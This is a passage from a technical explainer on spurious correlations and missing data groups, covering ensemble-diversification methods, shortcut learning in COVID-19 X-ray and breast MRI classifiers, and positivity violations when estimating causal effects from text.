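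Information can also come from several labelled sources if the spurious link differs between them. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) measures this variation with a number $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is zero, the stable features can be unidentifiable even with unlimited data. If $\gamma$ is positive and the shifts go in enough different directions, the stable features can be recovered, and in one setting the number of examples needed grows in proportion to $1/\gamma^2$. A few very different sources can therefore be more useful than many similar ones.

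### Architecture, pretraining and the number of models

Even with suitable unlabelled data, disagreement alone doesn't lead to the right rule. Benoit and colleagues prove that for $n$ unlabelled examples there can be $2n-1$ classifiers, each at most 50% accurate, such that no two agree on more than half of the examples. For four images whose true labels are 1111, seven such classifiers could output 0000, 1100, 0011, 1010, 0101, 1001 and 0110. These are as diverse as the loss requires, but even the best of them gets only two images right.

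The methods work because training favours some rules over others, and which rules it favours depends on the network and its starting weights. Benoit and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy on the altered Waterbirds data with different networks, some of them pretrained on ImageNet.

| Network | D-BAT, second model | DivDis, best head |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no pretraining | 15.0% | 25.0% |
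| ResNet-50, pretrained without labels (MoCo-v2) | 36.1% | 49.4% |
| ResNet-50, pretrained with labels | 67.7% | 70.5% |
| Vision transformer, pretrained with labels | 57.2% | 22.7% |

Without pretraining, both methods do worse than guessing. This fits the evidence from Kirichenko and colleagues that much of a network's ability to recognise birds can come from ImageNet. The best network also depends on the task. On Office-Home, which has pictures of 65 kinds of everyday objects, the vision transformer reached 79.2% with D-BAT, while the ResNet-50 pretrained with labels reached 58.2%. A network's accuracy on ImageNet did not reliably predict how well it would do on these tasks.

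Which network works better also depends on the unlabelled data. In another experiment, three rules fitted the training labels equally well: the true one, one that a simple feed-forward network tends to learn, and one that a ResNet-18 tends to learn. When the feed-forward network's rule was wrong on all the unlabelled images and the ResNet's was right on half, D-BAT scored 89.2% with the feed-forward network and 56.7% with the ResNet. When the two spurious rules swapped roles, the scores were 55.4% and 77.0%. D-BAT needs its first model to be wrong on the unlabelled data, and which rule that model learns depends on the architecture.

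Training more models did not compensate for a poor choice of network. Increasing the number from two to five did not meaningfully improve either method, and DivDis got worse with 64 heads, apparently because averaging the loss over so many pairs makes it hard to optimize.

### Ensembles without a disagreement loss

A plain ensemble trains several networks from different random starting points and averages their predictions. The networks all favor easy cues, so they tend to make the same mistake. On the altered Waterbirds data, Lee and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 34.8% for an ensemble of two. Using target labels to pick the better network raised this only to 36.0%, compared with 82.4% for DivDis. The labels helped little because neither network had learned to classify images by the bird.

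Plain ensembles can help when the spurious cue is harder to learn. In *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Hidayat (2026) placed black digits on photographs and gave each digit its own set of backgrounds. No two digits shared a background, so the background always determined the digit in training, whether each digit had one background or 64. But a network that relies on backgrounds has to memorize more of them as the sets grow.

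In the main test, Hidayat kept the same backgrounds but shuffled which digits they went with. The results are for a small convolutional network trained with squared error.

| Backgrounds per digit | One network | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37.5% | 42.1% |
| 8 | 71.3% | 88.4% |
| 32 or more | above 91% | little further gain |

The largest gain was 17.1 percentage points, with eight backgrounds per digit. In that setting, predictions matched the digit formerly paired with the background on 16.3% of images, down from 26.9%. Averaging could not correct the shortcut when there were very few backgrounds, because every network learned it. With many backgrounds, a single network already relied mostly on the digit.

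The benefit depends heavily on the loss function, the test backgrounds and the size of the network. With cross-entropy loss, the largest gain was 5.3 points. On backgrounds that were new to the networks, the largest gain was 21.9 points, with four backgrounds per digit. However, that test changes the images as well as the correlation. Larger networks could memorize more backgrounds, and two of them scored only 13.0% and 26.6% with eight backgrounds per digit. Hidayat did not test natural datasets, so the experiment is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the benefit elsewhere.

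### Doing without target data

*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) addresses the case where no suitable target images are available. It trains models to disagree on hard examples from the training set, and reports benefits at the scale of ImageNet. This is a sensible substitute if some of the hard examples contradict the spurious cue. When the cue and the label are completely correlated, none of them do, and disagreement on a training image means at least one model gets its label wrong.

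*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) also objects that the target distribution may not be known in advance. It tries to counter gradient starvation so that a single network learns more features from the existing data. The first version failed on larger image networks, but a related method substantially outperformed earlier ones. When bird and background are completely correlated, a network that learns both would be a better starting point, but someone would still have to specify which one the label refers to.

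## Medical images in which the label comes with its source

In most of the experiments so far, researchers created the empty groups on purpose by deleting images. Developers of medical AI have also created them accidentally by taking images with a disease from one collection and images without it from another. The collection then predicts the label perfectly, and a model can use any difference between the two collections, such as the scanner or the patients' ages, as a cue.

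### COVID-19 X-rays from two collections

Chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce in early 2020. Many developers took theirs from a public repository of images gathered from scientific papers and websites, and added COVID-free images from older hospital collections. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this practice with two such sources:

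| | GitHub-COVID repository | US National Institutes of Health |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 408 | 0 |
| No COVID-19 | 0 | 112,120 |

Two of the four groups are empty, so the correlation is complete. (In NuRD's chest X-ray test, a tenth of each class came from the other collection.) Networks trained on these images did very well on held-out images from the same sources, but lost half their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain.

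The 1,596 positive Spanish images came from one collection, and the 96,270 negative ones came from another, recorded at a single hospital in earlier years. DeGrave and colleagues had expected these images to make better training data because both classes came from the same region. Networks trained on them also did well on held-out images and poorly on the other dataset. Drawing both classes from one region had not helped, because each collection still supplied only one label.

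Neither network size nor a difference in labeling seems to explain the drop. Larger networks may be more prone to learning shortcuts, but much simpler models did no better on the external images. The positive label might also have meant different things, because published X-rays tend to show visible disease while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. But the drop persisted when DeGrave and colleagues counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

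Heat maps were made for individual images to find out what the networks used. Some highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm, or the laterality marker, a letter that identifies the patient's left or right side. The style of the marker differed between the collections.

Exchanging the markers of one positive and one negative image raised the model's odds of COVID-19 about a million-fold for the negative image and lowered them by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. At most four of 1,000 random patches of the same size had a larger effect. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to appear in the positive collection, multiplied the odds by about 700. These are single examples, but they show that a medically irrelevant detail could determine the model's diagnosis.

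### Children as controls

*Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 61 studies of COVID-19 models for X-rays and CT scans and judged none of the models fit for clinical use. In 16 of the studies, the control group came from a pneumonia dataset whose patients were all aged one to five. Many of these studies did not mention the children's ages. A model trained on such controls and on adults with COVID-19 can score well by telling children from adults.

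The two age ranges don't overlap. *On the Composition and Limitations of Publicly Available COVID-19 X-Ray Imaging Datasets* (Garcia Santa Cruz, Sölter and colleagues, 2020) reports that the youngest patient in the main COVID-19 repository was 20, so any age cutoff between 5 and 20 would separate the classes perfectly. Reweighting by age can't correct this, because no age appears with both labels.

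Developers could also inherit the problem by downloading a ready-made dataset. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues describe a popular one on the data-science site Kaggle that combined COVID-19 images with the children's X-rays. It recorded where each image came from but nothing about the patients. Roberts and colleagues call datasets assembled from other datasets and redistributed under a new name "Frankenstein datasets". In one study they reviewed, the researchers reported an external test on such a dataset without realising that it contained their training images.

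Similar combinations of sources also appear outside COVID-19 research. DeGrave and colleagues cite examples in work on tuberculosis and skin lesions. The survey *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* gives the same warning about public X-ray collections in general.

### SpurBreast: the same gap with different properties

The COVID-19 collections differ in many ways at once, so they can't show which differences matter. *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) varies one property at a time. It uses breast MRI scans of more than 900 patients, all with invasive cancer. Each scan has about 250 slices, and the task is to tell slices with a tumour from slices without one. The dataset leaves out slices close to the edge of a tumour.

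They first set aside 150 randomly chosen patients for the test. For the training and validation data, they took all slices with a tumour from patients with one property and all slices without a tumour from patients with another. In the ethnicity split, the tumour slices came from Caucasian patients and the tumour-free slices from Asian patients, so both the training and validation data lacked tumour slices from Asian patients and tumour-free slices from Caucasian patients. The test patients were not selected by property.

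Won and colleagues examined more than 100 properties and report results for five. Many of the others had too many missing values or too few patients in one category to use. Magnetic field strength is 1.5 or 3 tesla, depending on the scanner. Surgery type is the operation planned for the patient. Vertical alignment is an artificial property that records whether someone flipped the image upside down. The table gives accuracies for ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT), both pretrained on ImageNet.

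| Property tied to the label | ResNet-50, validation | ResNet-50, test | ViT, validation | ViT, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (400 training patients) | 75% | 77% | 76% | 81% |
| Surgery type | 70% | 74% | 75% | 77% |
| Ethnicity | 85% | 72% | 81% | 71% |
| Menopause | 85% | 71% | 71% | 69% |
| Magnetic field strength | 99% | 52% | 99% | 55% |
| Vertical alignment | 100% | 52% | 100% | 52% |

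Field strength and vertical alignment reduced test accuracy to about the level of guessing. Ten repetitions with different patients gave the same result, with accuracy of about 100% in validation and 50% in the test. Surgery type had little effect on accuracy. Ethnicity and menopause had intermediate effects, but these may partly have another cause, because each patient in those splits supplied slices of only one class, while a patient in the comparison data could supply both. The ethnicity split also had the fewest training images. With a similarly small training set and no spurious link, the networks scored 77% and 79% in the test.

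The two scores of 52% seem to have different explanations. With field strength, the networks called 1.5-tesla images positive and 3-tesla images negative, which would be right about half the time if tumours were equally common on both scanners. With vertical alignment, they appear to have called nearly every test slice tumour-free, recognising only 4% or 5% of the tumours. (The paper labels these figures as predictive values, but they fit the reported accuracies only if they are the share of each class that the network classified correctly.) The near-uniform tumour-free calls suggest that nearly all the test slices had the orientation that went with "no tumour" in training, so the test contained only one of the two missing groups.

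All five splits have the same two empty groups, but the loss of accuracy ranges from a few points to 25 or more. An empty group therefore harms accuracy only if the network can detect the attribute in the image and relies on it over the core feature. Tumours are hard to recognise here even without a spurious link, which gives an easy cue a large advantage, as in the experiments with cues that always agree. Surgery type may be hard to detect from a single slice, or the network may be able to detect it but still rely on the tumour. Won and colleagues did not train networks to predict the attributes themselves, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

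People cannot reliably judge by eye which cues a network can detect. Won and colleagues found the 1.5-tesla and 3-tesla images visually indistinguishable, yet field strength was one of the two strongest cues. The paper does not report accuracy by group, so accuracy on tumours in Asian patients could be much lower than the 72% reported for ethnicity.

### Counting labels by source

The simplest check is to count how many images of each label come from each source, as in the table of COVID-19 X-rays above. Developers can do the same for age bands, scanners and any other recorded attribute before training. A zero means the group is missing from the data, though SpurBreast shows that developers can't predict from the count alone how much accuracy will suffer.

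The source of an image can be a strong shortcut even when every combination of source and label appears in the data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, combined X-rays from two hospital systems with very different rates of pneumonia. Ranking patients only by the rate in their hospital system gave an AUC of 0.861, well above the 0.5 expected by chance. A network trained on both systems reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from those systems but 0.815 on images from a third.

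The count also depends on the quality of the records. If a developer treats a merged dataset as one source, that source has both labels and the table shows no problem. Checking attributes one at a time can miss a gap in their combinations, such as a hospital that has both labels and patients of all ages but no older patients without the disease. A developer also cannot count an attribute that was never recorded. Harkness, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions*, found that children's X-rays in COVIDx, a widely used merged dataset, were almost all in the non-COVID classes. They suspected that age was confounding the models but could not measure its effect because they lacked the patients' ages.

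Software can sometimes suggest groups by clustering a trained network's heat maps. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, report that one such tool performed poorly on complex features and very small groups. An empty group would be harder still to detect, since it has no images to cluster.

### Predicting the source

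Another check is to train a network to recognise the source. When the correlation is complete, "COVID-19" and "GitHub-COVID repository" label exactly the same images, as "waterbird" and "water" did, so a high score could come from either the disease or the source. The developer therefore has to remove the disease from the task first.

Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, tested whether a network could identify an X-ray's source with most of the lungs covered. They shrank each X-ray until its shorter side was 360 pixels, then placed a black square of 300 by 300 pixels over the centre. A network could still tell four collections apart, with AUCs between 0.92 and 0.999 for each pair. A COVID-19 classifier trained on the same collections could therefore have performed very well without using the lungs.

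Covering part of an image can help detect a shortcut but may not remove it. In *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022) blacked out everything except the lungs before training and testing. This removed markers and image borders, but networks trained on COVIDx still scored high on COVIDx and much lower on another dataset, much as they had before. They attribute the remaining bias to overall differences in pixel values, such as contrast and noise, which extend into the lungs.

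Another way to take the disease out of the task, besides covering the lungs, is to train only on X-rays without disease, as Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) did in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*. They changed the contrast or sharpness of half of these images and trained networks to recognise the change. Before using a detector, they checked that it scored close to 0.5 on COVID-19 data believed to be free of the shortcut and close to 1 after they added the shortcut. On COVIDx, the sharpness detector separated positive from negative images with an AUC of 0.84 and the contrast detector with 0.81. On three datasets that medical professionals had assembled, the scores were between 0.45 and 0.56.

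A high score in these tests shows that a network can read the source, or a property linked to it, but not that the diagnostic network relies on it. A low score is reassuring only about the cues the test could detect. The detectors of Zhang and colleagues detect contrast and sharpness, so a difference in age would go unnoticed unless someone suspected it and built another detector. A developer who doesn't know that a dataset has two sources has no source labels for a network to predict.

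### Testing on the missing combinations

The most direct check is a test set that contains the groups missing from training. Dhont and colleagues came close to this with COVIDx, whose positive and negative images come from different collections, and BIMCV, a Spanish dataset that has both. They trained four networks on positives from one dataset and negatives from the other, then tested them with the sources reversed. The last two columns show the share of images the networks misclassified in the reversed test. Some of these shares are calculated from the reported precision and recall, using the 300 images per class in each test set.

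| Training data | Positives found, same sources | Errors on BIMCV images | Errors on COVIDx images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIMCV positives, COVIDx negatives | 98–100% | about 95–100% | 20–58% |
| COVIDx positives, BIMCV negatives | 84–94% | 92–96% | about 17–45% |

The networks were wrong on nearly all the BIMCV images, which came from a source that had supplied only the opposite label in training. They did better on the COVIDx images, probably because these came from collections absent from the training data. COVIDx takes its negatives from one repository and its positives from five others, so reversing the datasets did not reverse the label of any COVIDx repository.

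When Dhont and colleagues took both classes from BIMCV, the networks found only 59% to 71% of positive cases on BIMCV, but they found almost the same share on COVIDx, 57% to 72%. Zhang and colleagues found a similar contrast. A model trained on COVIDx had an AUC of 1.00 on its own test data and 0.57 to 0.61 on three other datasets. A model trained on data from a single health system, Henry Ford Health, had an AUC of 0.78 on its own test data and 0.75 to 0.79 on the others. The lower internal scores were closer to how the models performed on other datasets.

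An ordinary external test set is less informative because it may not contain the missing groups. Harkness and colleagues built one that took its COVID-19 images from one collection and all its other images from another, so label and source were still linked. Three published models scored 86% to 88% on COVIDx, 35% to 43% on this external set, and 22% to 45% on patients from a hospital trust in Leeds. Guessing among the three classes would score about 33%.

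Even the Leeds result can't show how much of the loss came from the sources, because the real task there was also harder. Of the 4,305 images from one collection that were labelled "pneumonia" in COVIDx, only 264 originally had that label, and many of the rest showed other conditions. The "normal" class also left out patients with other lung problems.

A good external score can also mislead, because some shortcuts work in more than one hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that, in images from new hospitals, networks could still recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from front to back or back to front. Hospitals often use the front-to-back view for patients too ill to stand. If COVID-19 patients are more often bedridden in both the training and the external data, a network can use the view as a cue and still score well on the external data.

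Roberts and colleagues recommend testing COVID-19 models on X-rays from before the pandemic, because any positive prediction on them must be wrong. If these X-rays come from the hospitals that supplied the positive training images, they also fill one of the two empty groups. Filling the other group, COVID-19 patients from the source of the negative images, still requires new images.

DeGrave and Janizek told Physics World that each institution in a study should supply both positive and negative cases, which would prevent the gap during data collection. Every hospital would then appear with both labels, but the same might not be true of every age, view or other attribute that differs between patients in the same hospital. If nobody recorded the attribute, an external test can reveal the problem only if the attribute's link to the disease differs in the external data, and even then the drop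 in accuracy would not identify the attribute.

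## Estimating the effect of a text when its words reveal the treatment

The medical collections were missing groups before anyone trained a model, but a researcher can also cause a violation by adjusting for too much. Suppose a company wants to know whether customers who write politely get faster replies. Tone is the treatment, and the subject of the email is a confounder, because it affects both how people write and how quickly staff answer. Nobody recorded the subject, so the researcher adjusts for the full text, which contains it. But the text also contains the tone, so given every word of an email, the probability that it is polite (its propensity score) is 0 or 1.

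In this invented example, every polite email contains "please" and every rude one contains "ridiculous".

| Email | Number | Answered within a day |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent, polite | 100 | 90 (90%) |
| Urgent, rude | 300 | 240 (80%) |
| Routine, polite | 400 | 200 (50%) |
| Routine, rude | 200 | 80 (40%) |

Overall, staff answered 58% of the polite emails within a day and 64% of the rude ones, so politeness looks harmful. But within each subject, polite emails did 10 percentage points better. Adjusting for the full text can't recover this effect, because no rude email contains "please". The adjustment doesn't need the two words that reveal the tone, and without them the propensity score is 0.25 for urgent emails and 0.67 for routine ones, so positivity holds.

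Now suppose that all 400 urgent emails are rude and all 600 routine ones are polite, and that 320 of the urgent emails and 300 of the routine ones are answered. Dropping "please" and "ridiculous" no longer helps, because an email's urgency determines its tone. This is a true violation of positivity because the confounder never varies within a treatment group. The effect of politeness on the reply rate could be anything from −62 to +38 percentage points.

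A researcher could restore overlap by deleting the subject as well. Every email would then have a propensity score of 0.6. But the estimate would be 50% minus 80%, or −30 points, which mixes the effect of tone with the effect of urgency. So good overlap in a representation doesn't show that the representation is suitable for adjustment.

### Why more covariates make overlap harder

Researchers often adjust for as many characteristics, or covariates, as they can, to make unmeasured confounding less likely. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, show what this costs. They study strict overlap, which keeps the propensity score at least some fixed distance $\alpha$ from 0 and 1:

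$$\alpha\le P(T=1\mid X)\le 1-\alpha.$$

Many flexible estimators need this stronger condition for their accuracy guarantees, because their variance depends on one divided by the propensity score.

Many small differences in wording between the groups can together violate overlap. Suppose half of all emails are polite, and each of several words appears independently in 60% of polite emails and 40% of rude ones. Each word that is present multiplies the odds of politeness by 1.5. With five such words, an email containing all of them has a propensity score of 0.88. With six, the score is 0.92, which violates strict overlap for $\alpha=0.1$. With 100, a classifier that counts the words identifies the tone correctly about 98% of the time, whereas under strict overlap no classifier could exceed 90%.

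D'Amour and colleagues derive a limit on how far the two groups' averages can differ. For $p$ covariates and treatment groups of equal size,

$$\frac1p\sum_{k=1}^{p}\big|\mu_1^{(k)}-\mu_0^{(k)}\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{\lVert\Sigma\rVert}{p}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}-4\right)}.$$

Here $\mu_1^{(k)}$ and $\mu_0^{(k)}$ are the treated and untreated averages of covariate $k$, and $\lVert\Sigma\rVert$ is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix in either group. This eigenvalue is large when the covariates are highly correlated. For independent covariates with variance 1 and $\alpha=0.1$, the average difference is at most 0.84 standard deviations with 10 covariates, 0.27 with 100, and 0.027 with 10,000. So with many covariates, strict overlap requires the groups to be almost balanced on average, as in a randomized trial. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls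 this a strong requirement for observational studies.

The limit is looser if the covariates largely repeat the same information, because $\lVert\Sigma\rVert$ can then grow as fast as $p$. Strict overlap can also hold if treatment depends on only a few of the covariates.

Trimming is a poor remedy when the groups are easy to tell apart. The share of the sample with scores between $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$ cannot exceed the best classifier's error rate divided by $\alpha$. In the example with 100 words, the error rate is about 2.2%, so trimming at 0.1 and 0.9 would keep at most 22% of the emails. D'Amour and colleagues suggest looking instead for methods that remove information about the treatment from the covariates while still controlling for confounding.

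### Predicting the outcome under both tones

Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, propose such a method for text. In their causal graph, a writer chooses a tone $T$ and other properties of the text, such as its subject, that may be correlated with tone. One part of the text depends only on tone, a second only on the other properties, and a third on both. The reader perceives the tone from the text, and the outcome $Y$ depends on the perceived tone and on the second and third parts. The first part affects the outcome only through the perceived tone, so the adjustment can leave it out. In the first email example, "please" and "ridiculous" belong to this part.

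The method needs three assumptions: the graph is correct, readers perceive the tone that the writer intended, and both tones are possible given the two parts that remain. Nobody has to sort the words into parts. The method instead reduces each text $X$ to two predicted outcomes,

$$r(X)=\big(Q(0,X),\,Q(1,X)\big),$$

where $Q(t,X)$ is the expected outcome if the reader perceives tone $t$ and the rest of the text stays the same. For the emails, $r$ is $(0.8, 0.9)$ if the subject is urgent and $(0.4, 0.5)$ if it is routine. These numbers carry what the adjustment needs but don't reveal the tone. Under the three assumptions, the propensity score given $r(X)$ is always strictly between 0 and 1, because it averages scores that are.

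The estimation takes three steps:

1. Fine-tune DistilBERT, a small language model, with two outputs that predict the outcome under each tone. A third output predicts the tone itself, to discourage the network from discarding confounding information. The predictions for each text come from a network trained on other texts.
2. Estimate $\hat g$, the probability of the treatment given the two predicted outcomes. This step ignores the third output.
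3. Combine the predictions, with $n_1$ as the number of treated texts:

$$\hat\tau=\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_i\left[T_i-(1-T_i)\frac{\hat g_i}{1-\hat g_i}\right]\big(Y_i-\hat Q(0,X_i)\big).$$

This estimates the effect of tone for texts like the treated ones. In the first email example, staff answered 290 of the 500 polite emails, and exact predictions would give 240 answers had those emails been rude, so the effect is 50 out of 500, or 10 percentage points. The estimate also uses the rude emails to correct any errors in the predictions, weighting urgent emails by 1/3 and routine ones by 2 so that their mix of subjects matches that of the polite emails. With this correction, valid confidence intervals require the outcome model's typical error to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$ as the number of texts $n$ grows, a weaker requirement than the $n^{-1/2}$ needed when the estimate relies on the outcome model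 alone.

### Simulated outcomes for real reviews

Gui and Veitch tested the method on 10,685 Amazon reviews of music products, using simulated outcomes so that the true effect was known. The treatment was a five-star review, as opposed to one or two stars, and the confounder was whether the product was a CD. The true propensity scores were 0.6 for CDs and 0.8 for other products, so overlap held when the adjustment kept only the confounder. They varied the noise, the strength of confounding and the true effect, which was 0 or 1.

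| Estimator | Bias across eight settings | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted difference | 1.07 to 2.15 | not reported |
| Outcome model alone | 0.08 to 0.56 | 0% to 2% |
| Gui and Veitch's method | 0.002 to 0.11 | 57% to 87% |

The method had less bias than the outcome model alone in seven of the eight settings. Its confidence intervals were still too narrow, which Gui and Veitch attribute to errors in the predicted outcomes. Their theory allows a simple nearest-neighbour method in the second step, but coverage fell to between 0% and 39% when they used it.

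They also analysed real complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Polite complaints were 3.8 percentage points less likely to get a response within 15 days, but after adjustment, politeness was estimated to raise the chance by 20 points. The sign reversed, as it did in the email example, though here the true effect is unknown.

### A network can still encode the tone

The predicted outcomes are useful only if the network learns to predict them well, and no training text shows what would have happened if a polite email had been rude. The network's output for rude emails is trained only on rude emails, but it must also make predictions for polite ones. If it relies on the word "ridiculous" instead of the email's subject, the predictions can still reveal the tone.

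Imai and Nakamura (2024), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, object to the output that predicts the treatment. If a representation predicts the treatment as well as the full text does, its propensity scores are also 0 and 1. Their own method has a language model reproduce each text and takes the model's internal representation of it. A network trained to predict only the outcome then compresses this representation, and a separate step estimates the propensity scores from the compressed version.

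They applied both methods to 5,291 ratings (from 0 to 100) of political candidates' biographies, with a mention of military experience as the treatment. Their method estimated an effect of 4.9 points, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 8.6. Gui and Veitch's method estimated an implausible 45.7 points, and all of its propensity scores were below 0.01 or above 0.99.

Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, also found poor overlap when using Gui and Veitch's method. In simulations based on Amazon health-product reviews, typically only 2% to 6% of the texts had propensity scores between 0.1 and 0.9. But their results are also evidence against leaving treatment prediction out of training altogether. TextCause, which leaves it out, was about as biased as the unadjusted difference when the outcome was binary. Confounders by definition help to predict the treatment, so a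 network that isn't trained to predict it may miss them.

Their solution is to hide the words that define the treatment, here a list of positive and negative sentiment words, before the network learns its representation. If the remaining text carries no information about the treatment beyond the confounders, and the confounders overlap, then any representation of that text overlaps too. In the health-product simulations, masking typically left 87% to 98% of texts with scores between 0.1 and 0.9. Masking also had the lowest mean squared error in three of four settings. With strong confounding and a binary outcome, its bias was 0.10, compared with 0.23 for the unadjusted difference.

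Masking can itself reveal the treatment, because if only treated texts contain a listed word, only they will contain the marker that replaces it. Neubrander and colleagues therefore train the network on masked texts but give it the original texts when they estimate the effect. This gave better results in their tests, although their overlap guarantee no longer strictly applies.

A separate simulation with artificial documents shows the danger of removing too much. Erasing all linear information about the treatment produced almost perfect overlap, but it also removed information needed for the adjustment, as deleting the subject from the emails would. The bias was 0.110, the same as with no adjustment. Deleting only the treatment words reduced it to 0.009.

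### Selecting words from clinical notes

Text can also confound the effect of a treatment that is not part of the text. A doctor's notes may record symptoms that influence both the choice of treatment and the patient's recovery. *Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference* (2019) introduced CausalBERT, an early method that fine-tunes a language model to adjust for such confounding. The notes contain so much detail that a network may separate treated from untreated patients, even though the notes do not determine the treatment.

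In *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, Zhang and Cai (2025) call this an observational-level positivity violation. It occurs when a propensity score estimated from the full text is below $\epsilon$ or above $1-\epsilon$, although the true score, given only the confounding words, lies between those limits. In their model, the other words add no information about the treatment, so the extreme scores are estimation errors. In the emails, by contrast, the full text would determine the tone even in an unlimited sample.

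Confounding-Aware Token Rationalization (CATR) gives each token (a word or part of a word) a weight between 0 and 1. It trains the weights together with models of the treatment and the outcome, using two penalties. The first favours putting most of the weight on a few tokens. The second penalizes dependence between the treatment residual $T-\hat g$ and the outcome residual $Y-\hat Q_T$, which are the parts of the treatment and outcome that the models fail to predict. These residuals should be independent if the selected words contain all the relevant confounding information and the outcome's noise is independent of the treatment and the text.

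Zhang and Cai tested CATR on intensive-care notes for patients with sepsis. They simulated treatments and outcomes from words for shock and infection. "Weighting" below means inverse probability weighting, and "combined" means an estimator that also uses predicted outcomes.

| Method | Scores below 0.03 or above 0.97 | Error, weighting | Error, combined | Coverage, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
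| DragonNet | 28.9% | 1.188 | 0.320 | 85.0% |
| CausalBERT | 31.0% | 1.393 | 0.351 | 87.5% |
| DIVA | 1.5% | 0.936 | 0.470 | 72.0% |
| CATR | 10.7% | 0.704 | 0.261 | 90.0% |

CATR had the smallest errors in both columns. DIVA had by far the fewest extreme scores but the largest error with the combined estimator, so a representation with better overlap can still produce a less accurate estimate. Similarly, in a further test where the confounding information was spread over the whole note, selecting tokens slightly increased the effective sample size but raised the weighting error from 0.134 to 0.288.

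In the real data, the treatment was intravenous fluid and the outcome was readmission to intensive care. With notes and structured records but no token selection, 24% of the scores were extreme, and the weighted estimate was an implausible 74-point increase in readmissions. With CATR, no scores were extreme and the estimate was 2 points. This is evidence that CATR's estimate is more stable, but the true effect is unknown, so the comparison can't show whether it is more accurate.

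### What the data can test

To treat an overlap violation as only apparent, a researcher has to assume that the discarded words affect the outcome only through the treatment, and that the remaining confounders occur with both treatments. Imai and Nakamura call their version of this assumption separability, which requires that the treatment not be a function of the confounders and that changing the treatment not change them. They prove that separability implies overlap, so extreme propensity scores can be a sign that separability fails. In simulations where the treatment and the confounder were topics with many words in common, every estimator did badly, including theirs, and their method's propensity scores for untreated texts were clustered near zero.

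Propensity scores that look normal are less informative. In the email example with complete correlation, the network's output for rude emails is trained only on urgent ones, and could predict 0.8 for every email. The output for polite emails could similarly predict 0.5 for every email. Both outputs would fit the data, every propensity score would be 0.6, and the estimate would be the misleading −30 points. Gui and Veitch argue that the propensity score given $r(X)$ shows when identification fails, provided the network estimates $r(X)$ well. But that condition can't be checked here, because half of the predictions are for groups with no data.

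The residual test in CATR can also miss a dropped confounder. Zhang and Cai prove that the selected words are insufficient if the residuals are dependent, but independent residuals do not show that the words are sufficient. Suppose subject and tone always agree, and the outcome is a reply time with independent noise. A model that discards the subject can still predict the average reply time for each tone exactly. Its residuals are then pure noise, so they are independent even though the model has dropped the confounder.

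Even the first email table cannot show that "ridiculous" matters only through tone. The company's software might delay every email that contains the word. The table would look the same, but the delay could account for the entire 10-point gap, because every rude email contains the word and no polite one does.

Sensitivity analysis can show how much such omissions might matter. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) measures how vulnerable an estimate is to omitted text, based on how faithfully a representation captures the rest of the text and how much overlap it leaves. Another approach is to add assumptions. Puli derives conditions under which some effects are identifiable without overlap when the confounder is a known function of the treatment variables.

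A more direct test would use new texts. Imai and Nakamura suggest asking a person or a language model to change only the treatment feature, then collecting outcomes for the edited versions. The company would send rude emails without "ridiculous", and polite emails about urgent problems if the original data had none.

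## Language models fine-tuned on fully ambiguous data

Imai and Nakamura suggest rewriting texts to fill an empty group, but someone has to write the new versions and collect outcomes for them. A developer who has only the original texts needs another source of information. One source is a person, who can inspect which concepts the language model uses and rule some of them out. Another is pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from general text. The training sets in the main experiments below contain no counterexamples.

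### Male professors and female nurses

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built a fully ambiguous training set from Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies. They kept only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. Their test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

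A linear classifier was trained on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, averaged over the words of each biography. The language model stayed fixed. The classifier got the profession right for 61.9% of the test biographies. When the same answers were scored as guesses about gender, with "nurse" counting as "woman", 87.4% were right. A classifier that ignored gender would score 50% on gender.

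These two figures show what happened in the missing groups. Let $a$ be the profession accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and $b$ the profession accuracy on female professors and male nurses. In the missing groups, an answer that is right about profession is wrong about gender, so

$$\frac{a+b}{2}=0.619,\qquad \frac{a+(1-b)}{2}=0.874.$$

This gives $a=0.993$ and $b=0.245$. The classifier was almost perfect on the kinds of people included in its training data, and its predictions followed gender about three-quarters of the time on the kinds that were missing. Gender was evidently the stronger feature, in the sense used in the earlier experiments that compared pairs of text features.

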